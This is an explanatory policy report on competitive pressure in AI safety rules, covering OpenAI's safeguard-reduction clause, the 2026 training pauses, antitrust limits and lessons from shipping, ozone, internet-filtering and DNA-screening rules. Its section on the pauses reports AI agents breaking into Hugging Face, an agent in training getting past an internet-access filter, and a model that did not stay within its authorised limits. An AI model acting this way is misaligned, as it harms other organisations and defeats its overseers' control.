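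OpenAI has a narrower clause in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, under which it may reduce its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and remain more protective than the other developer. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after its agents broke into Hugging Face, so later versions may differ.

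The clause applies the marginal-risk argument to a company's own rule, and its last condition offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of attempts at some kind of misuse and a holdout's stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 30%, and they would still be more protective than the holdout's. The main protection is therefore the requirement that OpenAI judge the overall risk, which becomes easier to meet as the holdout's model becomes more widely available. The required public announcement helps by giving outsiders a chance to challenge that judgement.

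### The pauses of August and September 2026

Competition does not always push developers to give up a rule. In 2026, two leading developers paused work that their rivals could continue. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, announced on 18 August, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

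OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in training got past a filter meant to restrict its internet access. According to the Press Trust of India, the company said it would pause other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other work in which those models could use tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

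These decisions cost money, and no rival had to stop first. They are good evidence that a developer in a race can sometimes slow down. Some people inside the companies also thought the pace itself was a problem. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

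But the pauses were a fairly easy test. The companies acted after their own systems had broken into other organisations' computers or escaped restrictions, so carrying on would also have hurt them legally and commercially. The August pauses lasted only weeks and covered only part of the work. Both companies also held back at around the same time, which reduced the competitive disadvantage to each. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

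None of this shows that a company would keep to a rule for a year while a holdout overtook it. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, the incidents may have convinced the companies that the risk was higher than they had thought, which would make restraint more attractive. If so, their willingness to pause could fade as time passes after the incidents.

### How large a lead over China is enough?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Leaders of other American AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, soon supported him. But Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, mainly China. If they slowed down more, he said, projects linked to the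 Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep the lead as large as possible.

This is much the same limit as in the race model, with months in place of points. Even a fairly small lead can allow a modest slowdown to go on for quite a long time. Suppose the American lead over China is six months, which is within the range of several recent estimates. A complete pause would use it up in six months. If American developers worked at three-quarters of their normal speed while Chinese developers worked at full speed, the lead would shrink by a quarter of a month each month and last two years.

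It could last longer still if Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. A developer that relies on distilling American models has less to learn when those models stop improving. The calculation also assumes that China would continue at full speed, but it might slow down if its government sees the same dangers.

Zilan Qian, who researches AI development and regulation in China, doubts that any lead will feel large enough. Several people in Washington told her that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. US policy suggests to her that policymakers will always want a larger lead, in which case the time to slow down would never come. One way to increase the lead is to develop American AI faster, so trying to get far enough ahead to slow down may speed up development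 instead.

Qian thinks the fear of China draws on advantages that matter little in the short period of a slowdown. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but she says more power can't make up for Chinese developers' lack of advanced chips and memory. Talent is another of these advantages, but of 100 leading Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

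She notes that China has less electricity per person, but this is weak evidence of how much it could supply to data centres. Her argument about chips is much stronger. She is also right that a country that never says how large a lead it needs can use China as a reason to reject every slowdown.

Amodei could still be right that there is a limit on how much the United States can safely slow down, even if people in Washington exaggerate how close that limit is. Qian's evidence that China is well behind suggests that the United States has room to slow down now. Amodei's argument would be easier to test if he or the government said how large a lead would be enough, how to measure it, and what they would do on reaching it.

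### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

If a few companies are racing and all of them would prefer a slower pace, they could sign a contract to slow down, but antitrust law makes that risky. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, and a promise by several AI companies to delay their next models could look like one. Companies that break the law may face criminal charges, and customers can sue them for three times their losses.

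A safety motive is a weak defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that the law does not let competitors argue that competition itself is harmful. An AI company would be making a similar argument if it defended a joint pause by saying that competition made its products dangerous. A court might treat a possible catastrophe differently from unsafe buildings, but a company's lawyers would not want to rely on that.

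The suspicion is reasonable because a joint pause would also suit companies that wanted to keep prices high and stop smaller rivals from catching up. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention similarly worry that it could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The conflict with antitrust policy is sharper in some models of the race, which imply that fewer developers would be better, because antitrust authorities often try to prevent mergers that would reduce competition.

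Companies have safer options, such as each deciding on its own to pause and publicly explaining why. They can usually cooperate on safety research or technical standards, as long as this doesn't become a way to coordinate prices or release dates. Sharing detailed plans for unreleased models is riskier, though it could help rivals trust each other. An independent evaluator that reports only what is needed for safety would reduce that risk.

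A legislature can remove most of the legal risk by requiring the slowdown or by exempting a particular kind of agreement. Informal encouragement from officials does not normally give companies the same protection. The White House accord sets no common pace, so a signatory that wants to slow down still has to decide alone.

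## How were shipping and ozone rules applied to states that had not joined?

A legislature can order every AI company in its territory to slow down, but not companies abroad. Governments faced the same problem with unsafe ships and with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. States that had accepted the rules imposed much of them on holdouts by controlling what entered their own ports and markets. Every state eventually joined the ozone treaty. The shipping rules still have a large gap, which tankers carrying Russian and Iranian oil have exploited in recent years.

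### Flags of convenience

A merchant ship is subject to the law of its flag state, the country that registers it, and on the high seas other countries normally have no right to stop it. But owners can usually choose the flag. *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, from the UN shipping agency IMO, explains that some countries register only ships whose owners or crew have ties to the country, while others have open registries that accept foreign-owned ships. No binding international rules govern registration. A 1986 convention would have set some, but it never entered into force.

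A flag of convenience is the flag of an open registry that a foreign shipowner chooses for its lower taxes or laxer rules. According to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport*, owners in Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets at the start of 2026, while Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest registers. More than 70% of the world's merchant fleet now sails under flags of convenience.

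Shipowners can avoid a safety rule by registering their ships in a state that has not adopted it. Suppose a country requires its shipowners to carry larger crews and better lifeboats, at a cost of $300,000 a year per ship. An owner can re-register a ship in a state without that rule and keep sailing the same route. The first country then loses the registration fee, and the crew is no safer.

The International Transport Workers' Federation, which represents seafarers' unions, counted 48 countries with flags of convenience in 2025. It objects that these countries collect fees from shipowners without taking on a real flag state's responsibility for the crew. The federation campaigns against such flags, so it is not neutral, but the incentive it describes is real.

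### What happens when a foreign ship enters port

A ship that wants to unload in Rotterdam has to enter Dutch territory, where Dutch inspectors can board it regardless of which country's flag it flies. This is called port state control. It makes the port an enforcement point, where an authority can check for compliance with the rule and refuse passage.

In 1982, the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed to carry out these inspections together. A strict port acting alone could have lost business to a lax one nearby. Their agreement, the Paris Memorandum, now has 28 members, including Canada, although Russia has been suspended since May 2022. The consolidated text in the Centre for International Law's *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* (2019) sets out roughly the following procedure.

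1. A shared database gives each ship a risk profile, based partly on its earlier inspections. The profile determines how often inspectors board the ship and how thoroughly they check it.
2. An inspector examines the ship's certificates and condition, and looks more closely if something seems wrong.
3. If a fault is clearly hazardous, the authority detains the ship until the owner removes the hazard. If the port cannot do the repair, the ship may sail to the nearest suitable yard. For lesser faults, the authority may let the ship sail on and have them fixed at another port.
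4. The owner of a detained ship pays for the inspection, and the ship stays until the owner has paid or given a guarantee. An appeal does not release it in the meantime.
5. Members can ban a ship after repeated detentions. If its flag is on the Memorandum's black list of poor performers, the limit is two detentions in 36 months, and a third leads to a ban. The first ban lasts at least three months and the second twelve. The third lasts at least two years and can become permanent.

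Members can also ban a ship that sails despite being detained or fails to go to the repair yard. A ban applies at every member's ports, so an owner can't avoid it by sending the ship to Antwerp instead of Rotterdam.

Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections in 2025 and found faults in 9,879 of them, according to the organisation's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They issued 19 bans and detained ships 688 times, a rate of 4.18% of inspections, up from 4.03% in 2024. The rate remains well above its level before the pandemic, and the organisation found no single cause for the increase.

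Inspectors deliberately choose riskier ships, so 4.18% does not estimate the share of the world's ships that are dangerous. The rates by flag, shown here for 2023 to 2025, are more informative.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% |
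| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% |

The three biggest open registries do worse than Denmark, but all three are on the Memorandum's white list of good performers, so a flag of convenience doesn't have to mean a dangerous ship. Port inspections may be part of the reason, because a registry whose ships keep getting detained will lose its more careful customers. A detention can easily cost more than the repair would have. The owner of a ship that earns $20,000 a day loses $200,000 in a ten-day detention, on top of the inspection fees.

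### Applying a treaty to a state that never signed it

A treaty normally binds only the states that have joined it. The main ship-safety conventions still affect ships from non-member states, because a clause requires members to give those ships "no more favourable treatment" than ships from member states. Risk4Sea's *Ships of Non-Parties* lists the conventions that contain this clause, including those on pollution from ships, crew training and ballast water (water that ships take on for stability and later discharge).

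A ship whose flag state never joined the convention on ballast water has no certificate under it. When such a ship reaches a port in a state that did join, the Paris Memorandum requires the inspector to examine it in more detail, following the same procedures as for ships from member states. The inspector may consider other documents, but the ship's condition must be compatible with the convention's aims. Otherwise, the port must restrict the ship until it is about as safe and clean as the convention requires.

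Ships from a flag state that refuses to join must still meet the convention's requirements in that port, and they probably face a longer inspection as a result. The port state is setting conditions for entering its own territory, and an owner who dislikes them can trade elsewhere. The clause doesn't force any state to ratify the convention, and the flag state keeps its sovereignty.

The clause is also limited on the port's side, because under the Memorandum each member enforces only the conventions that its own state has joined. If the port state has not joined the ballast water convention, a ship may discharge its tanks there without anyone checking that it complies. The rule's effect therefore depends on how many useful ports are in states that have joined.

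### Tankers that avoid the ports

Port state control has little effect on a ship that never enters a member's port. The Paris Memorandum's 2025 report warns that substandard ships may pass through members' coastal waters without calling at their ports, and so avoid regular inspections under the Memorandum.

Many of these ships belong to the shadow fleet, a loose group of mostly old tankers that carry oil in breach of sanctions. The fleet grew quickly after Western governments capped the price of Russian oil in December 2022. The Atlantic Council's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* (2026) cites a shipbroker's estimate of 1,140 shadow tankers in August 2025, more than 18% of the world's oil tankers. Counts vary because there is no official definition of a shadow tanker. These ships typically hide their ownership and movements and lack insurance from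 the International Group, whose member clubs insure most of the world's ocean-going ships.

Some shadow vessels fly a false flag, claiming a registration that the country never gave them. Fraudsters set up websites for invented registries, some in the name of countries that have no international registry. CREA's *Flags of inconvenience* (2025), from a research centre on energy and air pollution, found that 113 shadow vessels had flown a false flag at some point in the first nine months of 2025. Falsely flagged vessels carried 11 million tonnes of Russian oil in that time, 13% of the Russian oil that shadow vessels transported. A false flag also voids a ship's insurance, so if such a tanker spilled oil off Denmark, Danish taxpayers could end up paying for the clean-up.

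However, a falsely flagged ship legally has no nationality, so no flag state can object when another country stops it. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a vessel on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel is stateless. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an EU naval mission used this power on 1 December 2026 to board the tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea and confirmed that it was stateless.

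Boardings are still rare for a fleet of perhaps a thousand tankers. France's foreign minister counted 18 inspections in total by early December 2026, six of them French, according to The National's *Paris summit puts Russian ships on notice of boardings* (2026). By comparison, the Paris Memorandum's members carry out 45 port inspections in a day. Boarding a ship at sea is harder than inspecting it in port because it takes a naval ship and a trained team, and it can be dangerous. After Estonia's navy tried to divert a suspected shadow tanker for inspection in May 2025, Russia sent a fighter jet and the Estonians gave up, according to The Straits Times' *Western allies to weigh more ship boardings to disrupt Russia’s shadow fleet* (2026).

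Even so, European pressure changed the owners' behavior. The number of falsely flagged vessels in Russia's shadow fleet fell from 101 in October 2025 to 45 at the end of June 2026, according to a CREA report covered in The Kyiv Independent's *Europe's crackdown halves shadow fleet ships sailing under false flags, report says* (2026). Several open registries also removed sanctioned ships. Barbados and Palau removed all of theirs, and Panama cut its number by almost two-thirds.

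But many owners found another flag. Since January 2025, 107 shadow vessels had moved to Russia's own registry. ICDS's *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from an Estonian security research centre, points out that a real Russian flag removes European states' best legal ground for boarding a ship, because the ship is no longer stateless. It also makes it harder for Russia to avoid responsibility for these tankers, which was part of its reason for using foreign flags. Few new ships were joining the Russian registry by June 2026, so the shift may be over.

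False flags are still spreading worldwide. The IMO's list of falsely flagged ships of all kinds grew from 529 in April 2026 to 587 in November. Iran's trade probably accounts for many of them. The maritime data company Windward found that 62% of the roughly 430 tankers active in that trade had false flags, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions* (2026). MarineLink's *IMO Approves New Guidelines on Ship Registration* (2026) reports that the IMO's legal committee approved guidelines in April 2026 to help registries check who owns a ship and whether its papers are genuine. The guidelines should help honest registries notice fraud sooner, but they are voluntary, and fake registries will ignore them.

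### How the ozone treaty dealt with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits chemicals which break down the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Damage to the ozone layer is mostly an additive harm, because a tonne of CFC-11 has much the same effect wherever a factory releases it. Each state that cut its emissions therefore helped even the states that did nothing, which gave states a reason to leave the cuts to others.

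If members closed their CFC factories while other states stayed out of the treaty, producers could also move to those states and export from there. The negotiators responded with a ban on trade with non-members, which members phased in.

1. From 1990, members could not import CFCs and the other chemicals then under control from non-members.
2. From 1993, they could not export these chemicals to non-members either.
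3. The import ban later extended to a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners.

The negotiators had also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. The members later decided that this was impractical, since a customs officer can't tell by looking at a circuit board whether it was cleaned with CFCs.

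The treaty let members trade as usual with a non-member if they agreed that it was in full compliance and it supplied the required data. This exception helped Taiwan, which could not join because of its disputed status but followed the treaty's limits anyway. Like the shipping clause, the trade ban was aimed more at what a state did than at whether it had signed.

Threats alone would have been a poor way to persuade developing countries to join, because rich countries had caused most of the damage and China and India did not want to give up cheap refrigeration to repair it. The treaty gave developing countries that used little of the chemicals ten extra years to meet its limits. In 1990, the members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer states pay the additional costs of switching to substitutes. If converting a refrigerator factory costs $3 million and the new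 process later saves $1 million, the additional cost is $2 million. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Protocol at the start. Twenty-two years later, in September 2009, Timor-Leste ratified it, making the Protocol and the convention it is based on the first UN treaties that every UN member had joined.

States must ratify later amendments separately, so a state can belong to the Protocol without having accepted a newer rule. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, for instance, limits hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but strongly warm the climate. Not every state has ratified it, and its own ban on trade with non-members starts only in 2033.

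### Why a trade ban can enforce itself

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett gives the best-known explanation of why so many states joined. No world government can punish a state for staying out of a treaty, so Barrett argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each state prefers to be a member given what the others are doing. The Protocol's trade ban helped because it made staying out more costly with every state that joined.

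Suppose that staying out saves a state 30, in whatever units it counts its interests, and that each member's trade ban costs it 2. If there are *n* members, its net gain from staying out is:

30 − 2*n*

With ten members, the state is 10 better off outside. With 15, it loses as much from the ban as it saves by staying out, so it has no preference. With 16, it is 2 worse off outside, so it joins. Its decision changes because membership has grown, even though its interest in the ozone layer is the same.

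If all states are like this one, there are two stable outcomes. Either nobody joins, because a ban by a handful of members is too weak, or everybody does. The same was true of the airlines that found luggage screening worthwhile only if enough others screened too. A trade ban can therefore keep a large treaty together, but something else has to make the treaty large first.

The Protocol had several ways of attracting enough members to make joining worthwhile for others. It would take effect only once at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it, so an early member could be sure that it wouldn't bear the treaty's burdens almost alone. Payments also help. If a fund gives the state in the example 10 for joining, staying out saves it only 20, and it joins once there are more than 10 members instead of more than 15.

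Some states may also want to join whatever the others do. Suppose 12 states join on that basis, and another eight would each save 20 by staying out. The 12 members' bans would cost each of the eight 24, so they join too. The 20 members' bans would then cost our original state 40, more than the 30 it saves by staying out, so it joins as well. It would have stayed out if only the first 12 had joined, because their bans would have cost it only 24.

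The United States was probably such a state, and few safety rules are so clearly in one large country's own interest. A 1988 estimate by its Environmental Protection Agency, which Barrett uses, put the country's costs from the Protocol's cuts at $21 billion and its benefits at about $3.6 trillion, largely from preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion. These amounts depend on assumptions about health more than a century ahead, but even a large error would leave the benefits well above the costs.

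The example treats every member's ban as equally costly, but losing the American market hurts an exporter more than losing a small island's. It also assumes that members will impose the ban, even though doing so reduces their own trade. Barrett answers that members had their own reason to go ahead, since the ban kept production from moving to non-members. If a ban costs a member 1 in lost trade, the threat is believable when the ban prevents 3 worth of damage from relocated factories, but an outsider has good reason to doubt it when the ban prevents only 0.5.

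It's hard to measure how much the ban contributed. Almost every state joined, so members rarely had to enforce it, and the funding and new substitutes arrived in the same years. Barrett doubts that a similar ban would work as well for climate change. Nearly every product involves some greenhouse gas emissions, so a ban broad enough to be effective would cost its members far more.

### The CFC-11 episode

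The Protocol required every member to stop making CFCs for almost all uses by 2010. Reported production of CFC-11, used mainly to make insulating foam, had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators leaks the gas for decades, so some emissions were still expected, but they should have declined gradually.

CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere, so even without any emissions its concentration would fall by only about 2% a year. Scientists can estimate emissions by comparing the actual decline with the decline expected from natural breakdown. In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues found that the concentration fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, then only about half as fast. They calculated that annual emissions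 had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%.

The most likely explanation for the slower decline was new production that nobody had reported. Montzka and colleagues found that changes in how air circulates between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks CFC-11 down, might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also carried other industrial gases, in a pattern that suggested it came from eastern Asia.

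Finding the source required measurements much closer to it. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues used frequent readings from stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island, where the CFC-11 concentration rises briefly when the wind brings polluted air. The researchers used computer models of the weather to trace that air back to the regions it had crossed and estimate how much CFC-11 each region must have released to produce the readings.

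Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Rigby and colleagues found no significant increase elsewhere in the areas the stations monitored, but much of the world has no station close enough to detect one. The rest may have come from China too, or from one of these unmonitored areas.

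Air measurements can trace emissions to a province but not to a factory. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies and reported in 2018 that 18 of them, in ten provinces, had admitted using CFC-11. Their main reason was that it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

The Chinese government inspected foam makers, closed illegal production sites and prosecuted some of those responsible. The sites and stocks it reported finding were small compared with the emissions, so most of the producers may have escaped notice or shut down before inspectors arrived. Global emissions fell quickly and by 2019 were back to about their 2008–2012 level, according to follow-up measurements that Montzka and colleagues published in 2021. The damage to the ozone layer was probably small because the illegal production had lasted only a few years.

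The trade ban did not apply to China, which had been a member since 1991, because it covers only states outside the treaty. The Protocol has a separate procedure for members that break its rules, which begins with advice and help and can end with the suspension of a member's rights under the treaty. The other members asked China for information and discussed how to fill the gaps in air monitoring, but did not suspend its rights.

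China's government had done more than join the Protocol in name. It had shut down legal production years earlier, and the factories were breaking its own law. A state can join a treaty in good faith and still fail to enforce it in thousands of small workshops. Every state had joined the Protocol by the time of the illegal production, which went unexposed for about six years.

### Conditions for enforcing a rule on outsiders

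Inspectors can pressure cargo ships in ways they could never pressure tankers that stay at sea. The ozone treaty worked better against states that had not joined than against hidden factories. Five conditions explain most of these differences.

1. **Visible breaches.** A port inspector can find a faulty fire door within hours. Illegal CFC-11 was much harder to see, but it left a trace in the air that its makers could not hide.
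2. **Passage through members' territory.** Cargo ships have to dock somewhere, and refrigerators go through customs. A shadow tanker can sail past Europe without calling at a European port, and an AI model can cross a border as a file.
3. **Costly exclusion.** A container line that lost access to European ports would lose much of its business. A tanker carrying Russian oil to Asia has little use for those ports, so a ban would barely affect it.
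4. **Affordable substitutes.** Manufacturers could replace CFCs, and the Multilateral Fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. When a substitute costs more than the banned product, as it did for the Chinese foam companies, some firms will go back to the banned product if they think nobody is checking.
5. **Few producers.** In the 1980s, a small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. Governments knew whom to regulate, and the large producers could expect to sell the replacements. The illegal CFC-11 came from small operations that were cheap to set up and easy to move, which is why a treaty that had closed DuPont's production lines had so much trouble with workshops in Shandong.

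## Why have some safety rules kept gaps for decades?

Gaps in some safety rules have lasted far longer than the illegal production of CFC-11. Many internet providers still skip a check that engineers recommended in 2000. Drivers in some countries could buy leaded petrol until 2021, nearly half a century after the United States began to phase it out. The technology to close both gaps had long been available, so a lack of technology can't explain why they lasted.

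### Forged addresses on the internet

Data crosses the internet in packets, each carrying the addresses of its sender and receiver. Routers need only the receiver's address to deliver a packet, so a packet with a false sender's address still arrives, just as a letter does with someone else's return address on it. Attackers falsify the sender's address to hide where an attack comes from, or to make other people's servers send so many replies to a victim that its connection fails.

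The network where a forged packet starts is the best place to stop it, because the operator knows which addresses its customers use. Source-address validation means checking outgoing packets against those addresses and dropping any that don't match. In May 2000, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, recommended this to network operators in RFC 2827.

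An operator that filters has to configure its routers, update the filters as its network changes, and accept some risk of blocking legitimate traffic. It gets little in return, because the filters stop forged packets from leaving its network but not from arriving. *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) points out that operators who don't filter save money and leave other people to deal with the attacks. Lone, Korczyński and colleagues (2020), who studied 334 internet providers, give the same explanation.

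Suppose filtering out forged packets costs each of 1,000 network operators $10,000 a year, and each filter prevents $50,000 of damage, spread evenly over all 1,000 networks. An operator that filters alone spends $10,000 to save itself $50. If all the operators filter, each spends $10,000 and avoids $50,000 of damage. The real incentive to filter is probably even weaker, because an attacker who can't send forged packets from one network can often move to another.

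But incentives can't be the whole explanation. Filtering incoming packets with source addresses forged to look internal protects the operator's own network, yet Luckie and colleagues found that 67% of the networks they tested failed to do this in at least one place, compared with about 31% for outgoing packets. A 2017 survey of 84 operators found that many lacked the time and knowledge to maintain filters properly. Routers also don't usually come with the check switched on.

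### Twenty years of measurements

Researchers have measured the gap since 2005 through the Spoofer project, which CAIDA, an internet research centre in San Diego, now runs. Volunteers install a program that sends packets with false sender addresses from their connection to the project's servers. If the packets arrive, the volunteer's network isn't filtering them. Many home routers rewrite the sender's address on every packet, which can hide whether the network filters false ones, so connections without such a router give the clearest results.

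On those connections, 20.4% of networks let forged packets out in one week of May 2006. In the year to August 2019, the share was 30.5%. In CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing* for November 2026, it was 26% (202 of 777 networks). The volunteers are not a random sample, and most of those in 2006 came through a single article on a technology website, so a difference of a few points means little. The safest conclusion is that two decades of asking networks to block forged packets have not closed the gap.

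The gap may be wider than these figures suggest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, combined several methods and found that only 11% of 2,648 networks filtered outgoing packets consistently. However, one of their methods tests networks from outside and can detect only a failure to filter, which lowers the result. Among networks using the newer IPv6 addresses, where they relied on volunteers alone, 80.5% filtered. The true figure for the older IPv4 addresses is probably well above 11%, but its exact value is unknown.

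*Martians Among Us* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that filtering of forged addresses is improving. Across 84 sets of measurements, a growing share of networks passed on packets with sender addresses reserved for private or local use, which should never appear on the public internet. This is only indirect evidence, because those networks might still block other forged addresses.

### What did telling the operators achieve?

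CAIDA tried to close the gap by telling operators about it. By December 2018, it had sent 1,877 private emails to networks that failed the test, with no measurable effect on outgoing traffic. In April 2018, it also began naming the networks each month on mailing lists that other operators read. Fixes then doubled, from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. The share of failing networks that fixed the problem within a year rose from 21% to 31% in Brazil and from 16% to 24% in the United States.

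A randomised trial later cast doubt on whether public embarrassment explained this apparent success. In *Deployment of Source Address Validation by Network Operators* (Lone, Frik and colleagues, 2022), researchers identified 2,320 operators in 118 countries that weren't filtering. They sent some of them private notices, contacted others through national security teams or public mailing lists, and left a control group alone. Some notices also mentioned what other operators were doing or appealed to the idea of returning a favour.

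In the control group, 112 of 345 operators (32%) seemed to fix the problem, as did 206 of the 637 (also 32%) that the researchers assigned to a plain notice. The extra appeals made no difference. An apparent fix could mean that somebody had switched off the device the researchers used to detect the problem, but that should affect every group about equally.

Matthew Luckie worked on both studies, and the second undermines the first. Many of the fixes after April 2018 might have happened anyway, because operators replace equipment and change their policies for their own reasons. The trial doesn't rule out a small effect from the public lists. In one analysis, operators named on them fixed the problem about 25% faster than the control group, but the margin of error included no effect.

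Promises haven't helped much either. In 2014 the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes the internet, launched a set of routing security norms that operators could publicly commit to. By August 2019, 159 of the 205 participating organisations said they filtered outgoing traffic. When volunteers tested members' networks from behind home or office routers, 25% of them let forged packets out, compared with 22% of networks in general. The members that failed had adopted the rule in name only, like some of the AI companies that promised safety frameworks. By 2026, only 1.6% of networks had joined, according to Wang and colleagues.

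A single network can leave a gap open for years. CAIDA first received forged packets from ACS-INTERNET, a North American network, in September 2016 and was still receiving them nine years later, according to its *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025). The *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists the network among the fixes.

Luckie and colleagues think the only likely way to reach the remaining networks is for equipment makers to turn the check on by default. Their figures imply that about 65,000 separately run networks existed in 2019, so persuading the much smaller number of manufacturers should be easier. Large companies such as Comcast and AT&T already filter throughout their networks, which suggests that size alone is no excuse. The American government could also require the check in the equipment and internet services it buys. But Luckie and colleagues heard that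 it had dropped such a requirement from one set of purchasing rules after cloud companies, some of which sell protection against the attacks the check would help prevent, called it too hard to implement.

### DNA made to order

Biology laboratories routinely buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. Careful suppliers compare each order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they investigate the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Scientists have known for more than 20 years that they can rebuild some viruses from synthetic DNA, so this check is one of the last chances to keep dangerous material from someone who should not have it.

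Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily screen both orders and customers. NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites an estimate that members hold 80% of the world market and infers that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. This figure is rough because suppliers outside the consortium may also screen, and a fifth of the market by value may not be a fifth of the orders.

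Screening orders for synthetic DNA costs the supplier money and delays some orders. The supplier also has to turn some customers away, and a rival that doesn't screen may get the sale. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, describes the present arrangement in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* as largely an honour system, and he wants Congress to make screening compulsory. His description may still be accurate even though his company would benefit from a law that put the same costs on its competitors.

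In the worst case, a single dangerous order could lead to an outbreak that spreads to people everywhere. This is closer to weakest-link harm than to additive harm, where each screened order would remove a little of the danger and 80% coverage would be quite good. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* warns that one poorly regulated supplier could defeat the system for everyone. The suppliers' share of ordinary customers is also a poor guide to where a dangerous buyer would go, because most scientists have no reason to care whether a supplier screens.

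*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. The funder wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Both targets are shares of companies, so the suppliers that meet them might hold much more or much less than 80% of the market. Monrad and colleagues also want policies that make it hard for a malicious buyer to tell which suppliers are lax. This would help a rule that only some suppliers follow, because a buyer couldn't easily find the ones that don't.

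### Screening rules in 2026

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national policy on DNA screening that replaces a 2024 framework and takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life science research must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Certified suppliers must use a screening system approved by the government's standards institute, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory.

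An institution that breaks the policy can lose its federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. That is a serious threat to a university, but it doesn't affect a company that takes no federal money. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone because running two systems is a nuisance. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also change the policy without the approval of Congress.

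A law could cover the whole American market. Senate bill S. 3741, introduced in January 2026, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The House also has a bill, and NTI wants Congress to combine the two. Compulsory screening has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who asked for it in a June 2026 open letter, reported in The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Both bills were still pending in November.

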